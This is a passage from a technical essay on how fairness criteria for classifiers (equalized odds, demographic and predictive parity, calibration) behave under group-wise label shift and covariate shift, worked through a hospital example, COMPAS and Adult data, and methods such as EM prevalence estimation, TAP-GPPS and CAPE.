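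Their test across American states is more informative. They trained models to predict high income on 80,000 Californians from the 2018 American Community Survey, and tested them in 11 other states where between 68% and 95% of residents were White. Here π is the White share of high earners in a state. If high earners of the same race had the same features in every state, the pooled TPR would follow the formula, and its slope against π would match the gap between the groups' TPRs. These are the results under equal opportunity, with gaps, slopes and distances in percentage points:

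| Training method | Accuracy | Average TPR gap between groups | Slope of pooled TPR, from π = 0 to π = 1 | Largest distance from target in any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 75.1% | 8.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Equal opportunity constraint in training | 76.3% | 3.6 | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| Adjustment of a trained model's outputs | 75.4% | 5.7 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Method of Taturyan and colleagues | 76.5% | 2.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

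The last column favours the new method, but the comparison is uneven because only that method was trained towards the target, which was the average of the two groups' TPRs under the unconstrained model. The two standard fairness methods stayed above the target in every state, so they scored worse for identifying more of the high earners. Another method, Shifty, cut the gap to 0.3 points, but its accuracy was only 64% and its pooled TPR was as much as 60 points from the target.

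The slopes do not match the gaps. With only 11 states, chance may account for part of the difference. But the constrained model's slope is more than three times its gap, which suggests that TPRs within each group also varied from state to state, along with the racial mix. Taturyan and colleagues likewise attribute a remaining slope in their demographic parity results to changes between states that do not exactly fit their assumption. When the assumption fails, a steady pooled rate is also weak evidence of equal opportunity. The unconstrained model had the flattest slope in the table but the largest gap between groups.

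## What changes while the error rates stay fixed

When group B's prevalence rises from 10% to 30% under group-wise label shift, the model's TPR there stays at 80% and its FPR at 10%. Most other figures that a hospital might track do change. Per 1,000 patients, they are:

| | Group A throughout, and group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 300 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 240 |
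| Ill patients missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 17% | 31% |
| PPV | 47% | 77% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are ill | 2.4% | 8.7% |

Missed cases triple because three times as many people are ill, and false alarms fall because fewer people are healthy. The staff who review flags now see 140 more patients from B. An unflagged patient in B is more than three times as likely to be ill as an unflagged patient in A. The model still satisfies equalized odds, but it has lost the demographic parity and predictive parity that it had on the day of the test.

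### Selection rate and PPV as functions of prevalence

Write μ for a group's prevalence. The classifier flags a fraction TPR of the people with the outcome, who make up a share μ of the group, and a fraction FPR of the rest. Adding the two gives

selection rate = μ TPR + (1 − μ) FPR = FPR + μ (TPR − FPR).

With fixed error rates, the selection rate is linear in the prevalence μ. The slope for the hospital's model is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so a 20-point rise in prevalence adds 14 points to the selection rate.

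PPV is the part of the selection rate that comes from people with the outcome, divided by the whole:

PPV = μ TPR / [μ TPR + (1 − μ) FPR].

The formula is easier to use with odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [μ / (1 − μ)] × [TPR / FPR].

A flag multiplies the odds of illness by the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, which is 8 for this model. Before the shift, the odds in B were 1:9, so the odds among flagged patients were 8:9, a probability of 47%. After the shift, the odds in B are 3:7, so the odds among flagged patients are 24:7, a probability of 77%.

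PPV rises fastest when prevalence is low. The hospital's PPV rises eight times as fast as prevalence when prevalence is close to zero, but only an eighth as fast when it is close to 100%. Asiaee and Aryan's warning that PPV can move a lot when prevalence becomes extreme is therefore true only at the low end.

Barenstein compared two versions of the COMPAS file, which show the same effect in real scores. Prevalence was about nine percentage points higher in the published file than in the other version. The PPV of a medium or high score was also higher, at 63% rather than 55% for black defendants and 59% rather than 49% for white defendants.

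### When demographic parity survives

Suppose that a classifier satisfies demographic parity in the source. Asiaee and Aryan write down the equation for equal selection rates in the source and again in the target, then subtract one from the other. The FPRs cancel, which leaves

(change in μ_A) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (change in μ_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B).

Demographic parity survives only if the change in prevalence multiplied by (TPR − FPR) is the same in both groups. Otherwise, the difference between the two products is the new gap in selection rates. In the hospital, the products are zero and 0.2 × 0.7, so the gap is 14 percentage points. A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR within each group always meets this condition, but its flags carry no information. If equalized odds holds and the flags are informative, demographic parity survives only if prevalence changes by the same number of percentage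 points in both groups.

Asiaee and Aryan also remark that demographic parity survives when prevalence changes by the same ratio in every group. That conflicts with their own theorem, as a second model shows. It has different error rates in the two groups, chosen so that selection rates start out equal:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 80% and 10% | 65% and 5% |
| Selection rate at the start | 17% (prevalence 10%) | 17% (prevalence 20%) |
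| Selection rate if both prevalences double | 24% (prevalence 20%) | 29% (prevalence 40%) |
| Selection rate if they rise by 6 and 7 points | 21.2% (prevalence 16%) | 21.2% (prevalence 27%) |

Doubling both prevalences opens a gap of five percentage points between the selection rates. The changes in the last row satisfy the theorem, because 6 × 0.7 = 7 × 0.6. They therefore keep the selection rates equal, even though the prevalences change by different ratios, 1.6 and 1.35. Multiplying both prevalences by the same ratio, other than 1, keeps the selection rates equal only if the groups also have equal FPRs.

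Unequal error rates can produce a large gap in selection rates even when prevalences are close. When Asiaee and Aryan set the prevalences for the two sexes in the Adult data to 20% and 25%, an unadapted model's selection rates differed by 15 points. With equal error rates, the gap could not have exceeded the five-point difference in prevalence, so this model was far from equalized odds. At prevalences of 8% and 45%, the gap was 22 points.

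### When predictive parity survives

Asiaee and Aryan's theorem on predictive parity has the same form. They conclude that if PPVs are equal across groups in both populations, then either the groups have equal likelihood ratios or the prevalences satisfy a nonlinear constraint that depends on the classifier's error rates. Equal likelihood ratios are not enough to preserve predictive parity. In the running example, the ratio is 8 in both groups throughout, yet the PPVs end up 30 points apart.

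Each group's likelihood ratio is fixed, so by the odds formula, the odds of the outcome among its flagged members change by the same factor as the odds in the whole group. PPVs that were equal therefore stay equal only if the odds change by the same factor in both groups. This condition holds whatever the error rates are, unless the classifier produces no false positives, in which case its PPV is always 100%. Ordinary label shift with group membership among the features multiplies every group's odds by a common factor, so it preserves predictive parity as well as equalized odds. In the hospital, the two groups' odds changed by different factors, 1 and 3.9.

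Real changes will rarely meet either condition exactly, but they may come close. In the COMPAS files, the odds differed by factors of 1.41 and 1.50, and the gap between the groups' PPVs was six points in one file and four in the other.

### Why calibration breaks

A hospital may also show doctors the score itself, and they will want it to be calibrated, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of illness. The score in the running example cannot have been calibrated in the source. Everyone flagged had a score of at least 0.5, so at least half of them would have been ill if the score were calibrated, but only 47% were. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves more generally that a set of flags can come from a calibrated score with cut-off c if and only if, in every group, PPV is at least c and the share of unflagged people without the outcome is above 1 − c.

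The score that gives flagged patients 0.47 and everyone else 0.02 was calibrated in the source population. After the shift, 77% of flagged patients and 8.7% of unflagged patients in B are ill, so both values are too low.

No imperfect score can avoid this problem if its error rates stay fixed. Take one group, and let x be the average score of its members without the outcome and y the average score of those with it. If the score is calibrated, the scores of all members add up to the number who have the outcome, so the average score equals the prevalence:

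(1 − μ) x + μ y = μ.

Now let prevalence change to μ′ while the group's error rates stay the same at every threshold. The distribution of scores given the label is then unchanged, and so are x and y. If the score were still calibrated, it would also be true that

(1 − μ′) x + μ′ y = μ′.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (μ′ − μ)(y − x) = μ′ − μ, and since μ′ differs from μ, y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y must be 1 and x must be 0. Everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

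The same algebra gives the size of the error. When prevalence rises, the average score rises by only y − x times that amount. For the two-valued score, y is about 0.38 and x about 0.07, so a 20-point rise in prevalence lifts the average score by about six points, from 0.10 to 0.16. The scores in B add up to about 163 expected cases per 1,000 patients, while 300 are ill. The hospital can correct the scores if it learns the new prevalence, but the corrected score is a different function.

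The proof works only if the error rates are stable at every threshold. A score with many values can stay calibrated and keep the same TPR and FPR at one threshold if scores rise enough among the people on each side of that threshold. Its error rates at other thresholds then change.

### The impossibility results for two groups

This proof restates one that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) gave in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They compared two groups at one time, rather than one group at two times. They proved that a score can be calibrated in each group and have the same x and the same y in both only if the groups have equal prevalence or the score predicts perfectly. A score that comes close to meeting these conditions must come close to one of those two cases.

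*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows the result graphically by plotting 1 − y, a version of the false negative rate for scores, against x, the matching version of the FPR. All calibrated scores for a group lie on a line through the origin with slope (1 − μ)/μ. For group B this slope was 9 before the shift and is 7/3 after it. The two lines meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. Under group-wise label shift, the model's point stays fixed while the line of calibrated scores moves away from it.

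Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the corresponding result for yes-or-no decisions, using an identity that rearranges the PPV formula:

FPR = [μ / (1 − μ)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV but different prevalences, they cannot also have the same TPR and FPR. Chouldechova used this to explain the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was about equally predictive for both groups. Recorded reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so a score with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

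Retraining the hospital's model cannot make it satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity again. As long as prevalence is 10% in A and 30% in B, no classifier that produces both true and false positives can have equal TPRs, FPRs and PPVs across the two groups.

Equal opportunity alone is compatible with predictive parity, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, but the FPRs then have to differ. If the hospital kept both TPRs at 80% and wanted a PPV of 47% in B as well as in A, it would have to flag 270 healthy patients in B instead of 70, and the extra flags would help nobody. Pleiss and colleagues similarly conclude that calibrated scores can equalize one type of error only if some randomly chosen people in the better-served group are given that group's average score instead of their own.

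### Which kind of equality matters

After the shift, the model still misses 20% of ill patients and flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups, so it still satisfies equalized odds. But the number of mistakes can differ between the groups, and so can the probability that a flagged patient is ill. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of these must be equal for the model to be fair.

The argument for equal error rates compares people who are alike in the respect that matters. If healthy people in one group get higher scores, Kleinberg and colleagues observe, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Loi, Herlitz and Heidari make this a general principle: people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal statistical prospects of benefit or harm. Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a longer sentence, the average difference in sentence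 between non-reoffenders in two groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in FPRs. With the COMPAS rates of 44.9% and 23.5%, a policy that added a year for a high score would make black non-reoffenders serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. This calculation does not involve prevalence, so the difference stays the same under group-wise label shift. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that unequal error rates can also influence who applies for a job or invests in skills.

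Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are in themselves irrelevant to fairness. In one example, a teacher grades two sections of a class with the same rubric, and 80% of the B grades in each section are correct. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while the second has 10 and 20. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in the first section and 4 of the 10 in the second, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. A student in the second section complains that the risk of this error was four times as high there. Long replies that the teacher made a mistake about this student but was not unfair to the section, because a B was equally reliable in both sections.

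Long asks whether the decision-maker sets the right threshold for acting on a given risk, and a model left unchanged after a shift may no longer do so. Suppose the hospital had a calibrated score and flagged everyone at or above 0.5. After the shift, the odds of illness at every score in B rise by a factor of 3.9. A patient in B with a score of 0.5 now has a 79% chance of being ill, and one with a score of 0.3 has a 62% chance but isn't flagged. In A, patients are still flagged at a 50% chance. Equalized odds can hold despite this difference. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, recommend treating people with similar risks alike, which would mean lowering the score threshold in B and giving up equal error rates. The hospital can defend unequal risk thresholds if errors harm one group more than the other, but a rise in prevalence is not by itself evidence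 of that.

Writers disagree about whether fairness requires a score to mean the same risk in every group. If a score of 0.5 goes with a 50% risk in one group and 79% in another, a doctor who knows this has a reason to read the score differently by group. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes that calibration within groups is the only one of eleven statistical criteria that fairness might require. Hedden imagines people in different rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm that predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. The algorithm is not unfair to the people in any room. But its PPV is 75% in a room with twelve coins marked 0.75 and eight marked 0.125, and 60% in a room with ten marked 0.6 and ten marked 0.4. Ten heads are expected in each room, so a difference in prevalence does not explain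 the gap. The error rates also differ, because they depend on how risk is spread within each room. Hedden's case therefore counts against requiring equal PPVs as well as equal error rates.

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that a score's meaning bears on what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what to do. It is also easy to satisfy calibration while treating people badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. The bank's scores can be calibrated for every racial group even if it shuts out creditworthy applicants from poor areas.

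Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, proposes judging a criminal justice tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority. If we judge the hospital's model similarly, by counting the people harmed, the 40 additional missed patients in B matter a great deal, even though each ill patient's chance of being missed is unchanged. The objection is that the count depends on the spread of the disease as well as the model's failings. The model would need a TPR of 93% in B to bring missed cases there back down to 20. But the count does show where a better model, or a second test for unflagged patients, would do the most good.

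Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness but not as unfairness in itself. That caution is needed here because the ratio is 90 to 20 in A and 70 to 60 in B, although the hospital has changed nothing. If the ratio uses rates instead of counts, as in Hedden's version of the criterion, it is one to two in both groups.

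Comparing selection rates can also wrongly suggest that a model is unfair. Under the four-fifths rule, a common check on hiring tools, a group's selection rate warrants scrutiny if it is below 80% of another group's. In the hospital, A's rate is now 55% of B's because more of B's patients are ill, so the model flags them more often. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that violating the rule does not legally establish discrimination, and that the rule catches some harmless practices while missing some that deserve scrutiny.

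*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice of fairness measure on how the prediction will be used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates may matter most for detention. Calibration matters most for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. After a population shift, a hospital where every flag leads to the same follow-up scan can therefore benefit more from equalized odds than one where doctors read the score and decide for themselves.

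## Recalibrating the score or moving the threshold after the shift

After the shift, a score that was calibrated in group B understates the risk there, so a hospital will want to correct it. The correction is simple and does not change how patients rank within a group. But if the hospital then applies its old cut-off to the corrected scores, it breaks equalized odds, which the shift had preserved.

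### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) illustrates the problem with a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A model trained on these people gives probabilities that suit a prevalence of 50% and are far too high for a general population where few people are ill.

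Bayes' rule gives the correction. Take one group, with prevalence μ in the source and μ′ in the target. In the source, the odds that a patient with features x is ill are

p(Y = 1 | x) / p(Y = 0 | x) = [p(x | Y = 1) / p(x | Y = 0)] × [μ / (1 − μ)].

Under group-wise label shift, the first bracket is the same in the target, and only the second changes. Dividing the target's equation by the source's gives

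new odds = old odds × [μ′ / (1 − μ′)] / [μ / (1 − μ)].

Saerens and colleagues derive a formula for any number of labels. It multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Asiaee and Aryan apply the formula separately in each group. If the original score is calibrated within every group in the source population, the corrected score is calibrated within every group in the target population.

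In group B, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 27/7, or about 3.86. A corrected probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, so the original odds were 7/27, a probability of about 0.21. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to the corrected scores is therefore equivalent to applying a cut-off of about 0.21 to the original scores in B, while the cut-off in A is still 0.5.

### What happens to the error rates

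The score in the running example was not calibrated, so take another model whose score was. It has three values, and in the source each group of 1,000 patients divides as follows:

| Score | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Corrected score in B after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 0.33 | 40 | 80 | 0.66 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 810 | 0.09 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags only patients who score 0.80. Its TPR is 40% and its FPR is 1.1% in both groups, and the shift changes neither rate. If the hospital corrects the scores and keeps the cut-off, the model also flags patients in the middle row in B, but not in A. B's TPR rises to 80% and its FPR to 10%, while A's rates stay the same.

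In B, the update cuts missed cases from 180 to 60 per 1,000 patients but adds 62 false alarms. Everyone it flags in either group is more likely to be ill than not. But an ill patient in A is now half as likely to be detected as an ill patient in B.

The first of Hardt and colleagues' two imaginary worlds works the same way. A feature has the same distribution in both groups given the outcome, so a score that uses only the feature satisfies separation. The outcome is much more common in the first group (88%) than in the second (12%), so the most accurate score adds a constant for the first group and subtracts it for the second. With their numbers, flagging everyone whose risk exceeds 50% gives a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 50% in the first group, and a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 2% in the second. A cut-off halfway between the feature's averages for the two outcomes would give a TPR of 84% and an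 FPR of 16% in both groups.

If the hospital instead flags the top 17% of patients, the effect depends on whether it ranks each group separately or everyone together, and on which score it uses. These are the results for the three-valued score after the shift, if the hospital chooses at random among patients with equal scores:

| Rule | TPR and FPR in A | TPR and FPR in B |
|---|---|---|
| Old score, cut-off 0.5 | 40% and 1.1% | 40% and 1.1% |
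| Corrected score, cut-off 0.5 | 40% and 1.1% | 80% and 10% |
| Top 17% of each group, either score | 80% and 10% | 49% and 3.2% |
| Top 17% of all patients, old score | 61% and 5.9% | 61% and 5.9% |
| Top 17% of all patients, corrected score | 40% and 1.1% | 76% and 9.0% |

Separate quotas again put B at a disadvantage, while ranking everyone by the corrected score favors B. Ranking everyone by the old score preserves equalized odds, because that score satisfies separation and the ranking applies one threshold to both groups.

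### Estimating prevalence without diagnoses

The correction needs the new prevalence in each group, and the hospital may not have any recent diagnoses. If the error rates have not changed, it can work backwards from the share of patients the model flags. Solving the selection-rate formula for prevalence gives

μ = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the running example, the original model now flags 31% of B, which gives an estimated prevalence of (0.31 − 0.10)/0.70 = 30%. It flags 17% of A, which gives 10%. Using the selection rate as the prevalence would have overestimated it by only 1 percentage point in B, by luck, but by 7 points in A.

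This is the two-label case of Lipton and colleagues' black-box shift estimation. For each possible prediction, they write an equation relating its frequency in the target to the unknown prevalences and the error rates measured on labelled source data, then solve the equations together. The method requires only that the equations have a single solution, which for two labels means that the TPR and FPR must differ. It works even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, but the estimates are noisy when the TPR and FPR are close, because the formula divides by their difference. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a version in 1966.

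Sampling error matters even for a fairly good model. If the hospital measured the model's error rates in B on 1,000 source patients and the selection rate on 1,000 target patients, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, which uses the whole score and not just the flags. It is an application of expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing, in this case the diagnoses. It takes four steps:

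1. Start with the source prevalence as the first estimate.
2. Correct every target patient's probability as if this estimate were true.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the three-valued score in B, the EM estimate starts at 10% and rises to 18%, 24%, 27%, 28% and 29% before settling at 30%. Each round increases the likelihood of the target data, which is the probability of seeing those scores if the estimate were true. EM needs reasonably accurate source probabilities, but black-box shift estimation does not.

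Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the method based on error rates, which was already standard. They trained neural networks on artificial data with a prevalence of 50% and applied them to test sets with other prevalences. When the true prevalence was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the older method 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true prevalence of 20%, EM estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, while the older method estimated 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. The comparison may be unfair to the older method, because Saerens and colleagues measured the error rates on the networks' training data, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is. Lipton and colleagues set aside half of the labelled data to measure error rates. In Asiaee and Aryan's experiments, the two methods performed almost equally well.

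Correcting the probabilities made the networks more accurate. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% achievable with the true prevalence. But when prevalence had not changed, correction reduced accuracy on the artificial data from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first running a significance test that compares the likelihood of the target data under the old and new prevalences. On the artificial data, the test detected every change and raised no false alarms in ten runs where prevalence stayed the same.

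An unnecessary correction can also break equalized odds. Suppose the prevalence in B is still 10% but the hospital estimates it at 12%. The correction then multiplies B's odds by 1.23, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the new scale corresponds to 0.45 on the old one. The hospital now flags patients in B whose original scores are between 0.45 and 0.5, but not patients in A with the same scores.

Both methods assume the same stability that preserves equalized odds. Suppose B's new cases are milder and the model catches only 60% of the group's ill patients. It then flags 25% of the group, and the formula gives a prevalence of 21% instead of the true 30%. The hospital would correct the scores too little and still believe that the TPR was 80%.

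### Adapting a classifier to demographic parity

Some organizations have to meet a standard, such as demographic parity, that no longer holds after the shift. Asiaee and Aryan designed the TAP-GPPS algorithm for them. It estimates each group's new prevalence by EM or black-box shift estimation and corrects the probabilities. For each selection rate in a range, it then finds the threshold that produces that rate in each group. It chooses the rate with the lowest estimated error, which it can calculate without new labels because the error depends only on the groups' sizes, their prevalences and the unchanged TPRs and FPRs.

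They tested it on artificial data in which the prevalences of two groups swapped, from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The equalized odds gap is again the difference in TPRs plus the difference in FPRs:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Equalized odds gap | Gap in PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged classifier | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New thresholds, no correction | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
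| TAP-GPPS with EM | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| TAP-GPPS with black-box shift estimation | 81.1% | 0.020 | 0.154 | 0.228 |

The algorithm nearly closes the gap in selection rates, but the equalized odds gap grows about fivefold and the PPV gap also widens. An informative classifier cannot have both equal error rates and equal selection rates when prevalence differs between groups, so some increase in the equalized odds gap was inevitable.

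Correcting the probabilities made almost no difference here. The correction preserves the order of patients within a group, so at a given selection rate the algorithm flags the same people with or without it. The correction changes only the selection rate the algorithm chooses. An organization that has already decided how many people to flag could reach demographic parity without it, by flagging the same share of each group.

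On the Adult income data, Asiaee and Aryan found that the algorithm lowered accuracy more when the prevalences were further apart. It reduced the gap in selection rates to 0.013 or less in all three tests. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.0% with prevalences of 20% and 25%, and from 84.6% to 82.1% with 15% and 40%. At 8% and 45%, the algorithm's accuracy was 80.6%.

### Proportional equality

*Fairness Through the Lens of Proportional Equality* (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2019) proposed, as an alternative to demographic parity, that the ratio between two groups' selection rates should match the ratio between their true prevalences in the target population. Their argument starts from the four-fifths rule. If 60% of one group and 80% of another are qualified, a perfect classifier produces a ratio of 0.75 and fails the rule, but it satisfies proportional equality, as a perfect classifier always does.

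Proportional equality conflicts with equalized odds for most imperfect classifiers. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different prevalences, their selection rates are proportional to prevalence only when the FPR is zero. In the running example, B's prevalence is three times A's, but its selection rate is only 1.8 times as high, because false alarms make up more than half of the flags in A. Proportional equality also doesn't constrain who is flagged within each group. A hospital that flagged a random 10% of A and a random 30% of B would satisfy it.

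In their later paper, Biswas and Mukherjee built CAPE, a procedure to aim for both this standard and accuracy. For each group, it trains ten classifiers on data resampled to prevalences of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It also builds a prevalence estimator like the formula above, but with average probabilities instead of counts of flags. When new data arrive, CAPE estimates the group's prevalence, runs all ten classifiers, and keeps the one whose selection rate is closest to the estimate.

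Their artificial data show what this does to error rates. The features had the same distribution in both groups given the label, and the classifiers trained on a prevalence of 50%. In one test, the prevalence fell to 20% in one group and rose to 80% in the other. CAPE was more accurate than an ordinary classifier, at 89% against 86% in the first group and 91% against 88% in the second. The published accuracies and selection rates also imply approximate error rates, on the natural assumption that the ordinary classifier flagged too many people in the first group and too few in the second:

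| Classifier | Group with 20% prevalence | Group with 80% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | TPR 85%, FPR 14% | TPR 88%, FPR 12% |
| CAPE | TPR 69–78%, FPR 6–8% | TPR 94–95%, FPR 21–24% |

The ordinary classifier stayed close to equalized odds, as the invariance theorem predicts. CAPE moved far from equalized odds because it used a different classifier for each group.

With the COMPAS defendants of 2013 for training and those of 2014 for testing, CAPE appeared to do the opposite:

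| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in 2013 | 32.7% | 48.6% |
| Prevalence in 2014 | 63.6% | 70.6% |
| CAPE's estimate for 2014 | 59.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary classifier | TPR 37%, FPR 13% | TPR 66%, FPR 26% |
| CAPE | TPR 70%, FPR 46% | TPR 73%, FPR 38% |

CAPE cut the gap in true positive rates from 29 percentage points to 3 and the gap in false positive rates from 13 to 8. The gaps shrank because the two prevalences had moved closer together, so CAPE flagged about 61% of white defendants and 62% of black defendants. A different change in prevalence could have widened the gaps.

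ProPublica's processing mistake also largely caused the rise in prevalence. In Barenstein's quarterly figures, the reoffending rate for all defendants stayed between 35% and 38% until the mistake took effect in April 2014. CAPE therefore adjusted for an increase that had mostly not happened, and more than tripled the share of white non-reoffenders it flagged. Its prevalence estimates were good for the data file but would have been poor estimates of the defendants' actual reoffending rate.

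In the medical expenditure data, where prevalence barely changed, CAPE widened the gap between groups in false positive rates from 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points and the gap in true positive rates from 2.2 to 6.3. But the ordinary classifier had nearly equal rates because it missed about 90% of the people with high medical use in each group. CAPE missed 43% in one group and 49% in the other, so few people would prefer the ordinary classifier, even though its error rates were more equal.

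### Updating without losing equalized odds

Asiaee and Aryan write that equalized odds "needs no adaptation" under group-wise label shift. The error rates do stay equal across groups, but the pair of rates that the hospital chose in 2019 may no longer be the best available.

Hardt and colleagues show that every group can reach any pair of rates that lies between the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR, and all the groups' ROC curves. These curves include the points reached by choosing randomly between two thresholds, which fills in any dents. Under group-wise label shift the curves stay the same, so the achievable pairs and the thresholds that produce them also stay the same.

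The best pair depends on costs and prevalence. Let μ be the overall prevalence, and let m and f be the costs of a missed case and a false alarm. When both groups have the same error rates, the average cost per patient is

μ m (1 − TPR) + (1 − μ) f FPR.

Each group's prevalence and size matter only through μ. Hardt and colleagues print a formula that leaves out μ and 1 − μ, so a hospital that copied it would see no reason to update after a shift.

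For the hospital, μ has risen from 10% to 20%. Suppose it uses the three-valued score and considers both kinds of error equally costly. Before the shift, the best common choice was to flag only patients with a score of 0.80. Now it is to flag those with 0.33 as well, in both groups. These are the errors among 2,000 patients after the shift:

| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Total errors | Equalized odds |
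|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old cut-off | 240 | 18 | 258 | Yes |
| Lower the cut-off in both groups | 80 | 160 | 240 | Yes |
| Correct the scores and keep 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 200 | No |

Because this score satisfies separation, the hospital can find a common cut-off by using the overall prevalence in the same correction formula. The overall odds rose from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so a corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to an old score of 0.31. The hospital applies that cut-off to both groups, instead of 0.21 in B and 0.5 in A. If it misjudges the overall prevalence, it picks a worse cut-off, but the error rates remain equal across groups. With separate corrections, a mistake about one group's prevalence makes the groups' error rates diverge.

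Equalized odds adds 40 errors here, all in group A, where the disease has not become more common. Lowering the cut-off catches 40 more ill patients in A but gives 80 healthy ones a false alarm. A hospital that considers this unfair to A has a reason to prefer separate corrections. If a missed case is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the objection no longer holds, because the lower cut-off is then better for A as well.

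If separation fails, each group needs its own thresholds, which the hospital can read from the source ROC curves. The hospital can still show doctors the corrected probabilities, as long as it uses these thresholds to flag patients. If doctors apply their own cut-off to the corrected probabilities, the groups' error rates will diverge again.

Equal opportunity leaves more room to adapt, because the hospital chooses one TPR for everyone and lets the FPRs differ. The number of false alarms at a given TPR then depends on how many healthy patients each group has, not just on the overall prevalence. If B has the higher FPR at a given TPR, a fall in its number of healthy patients lets the hospital choose a higher common TPR for the same number of false alarms.

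## When the outcome depends on the features

Group-wise label shift is a natural assumption in the hospital example, because the disease causes the symptoms that the model uses. In lending, the features mostly cause the outcome, since low incomes and heavy debts lead people to default. If incomes fall in one group, more of its members will default, and a larger share of the defaulters will have low incomes.

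When incomes fall in one group, the chance of default for someone with a given income and debts may stay the same. If it does, the change is a covariate shift. The group's error rates will change even if the lender keeps the same model and each score still corresponds to the same chance of default.

### Causes and symptoms

Asiaee and Aryan list credit risk, recidivism and medical diagnosis as settings that fit group-wise label shift. They consider the assumption most plausible when baseline risk or exposure changes but "how features relate to outcomes" does not. That phrase could refer to the chance of an outcome given the features or to the distribution of features given the outcome, and group-wise label shift requires the second to stay fixed within each group. Suppose a factory closes and many people in one group lose part of their income. The chance of default at each income may stay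 the same, while low incomes become more common both among people who default and among people who repay. Group-wise label shift then fails, even though baseline risk has changed and the effect of income on default has not.

Some of a lender's data behaves like symptoms. A missed credit card payment may show that the borrower is already in trouble, but it does little to cause a later mortgage default. Medical data can also include causes. The new contraceptive pill in Parikh and colleagues' example fits group-wise label shift if the model sees only a scan that the pill affects only through the disease. If the model also reads patients' medication lists, the new pill will appear on many women's lists, and the distribution of features given the label will have changed. Whether the assumption holds can therefore depend on the model's inputs as well as on the disease.

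### The error rates of a calibrated score

Suppose a lender's score S is each applicant's true chance of default given the lender's information, and the lender refuses everyone who scores at or above a threshold t. The outcome is default, so the TPR is the share of would-be defaulters the lender refuses, and the FPR is the share it refuses of applicants who would repay.

Such a score is calibrated, so a group's prevalence equals its average score, E[S]. To find the share of the group that would default and that the lender also refuses, count only the scores at or above t:

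P(Y = 1, S ≥ t) = E[S · 1(S ≥ t)],

where 1(S ≥ t) equals 1 for people at or above the threshold and 0 for everyone else. Dividing this by the prevalence gives the TPR. The same steps with 1 − S, the chance of repaying, give the FPR:

TPR = E[S · 1(S ≥ t)] / E[S]

FPR = E[(1 − S) · 1(S ≥ t)] / E[1 − S].

Both formulas still hold after covariate shift, because the score is still each person's true chance of default. But the formulas average over the group's members, and the mix of members has changed.

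Take a group of 1,000 applicants with three levels of risk, and let the threshold be 0.5:

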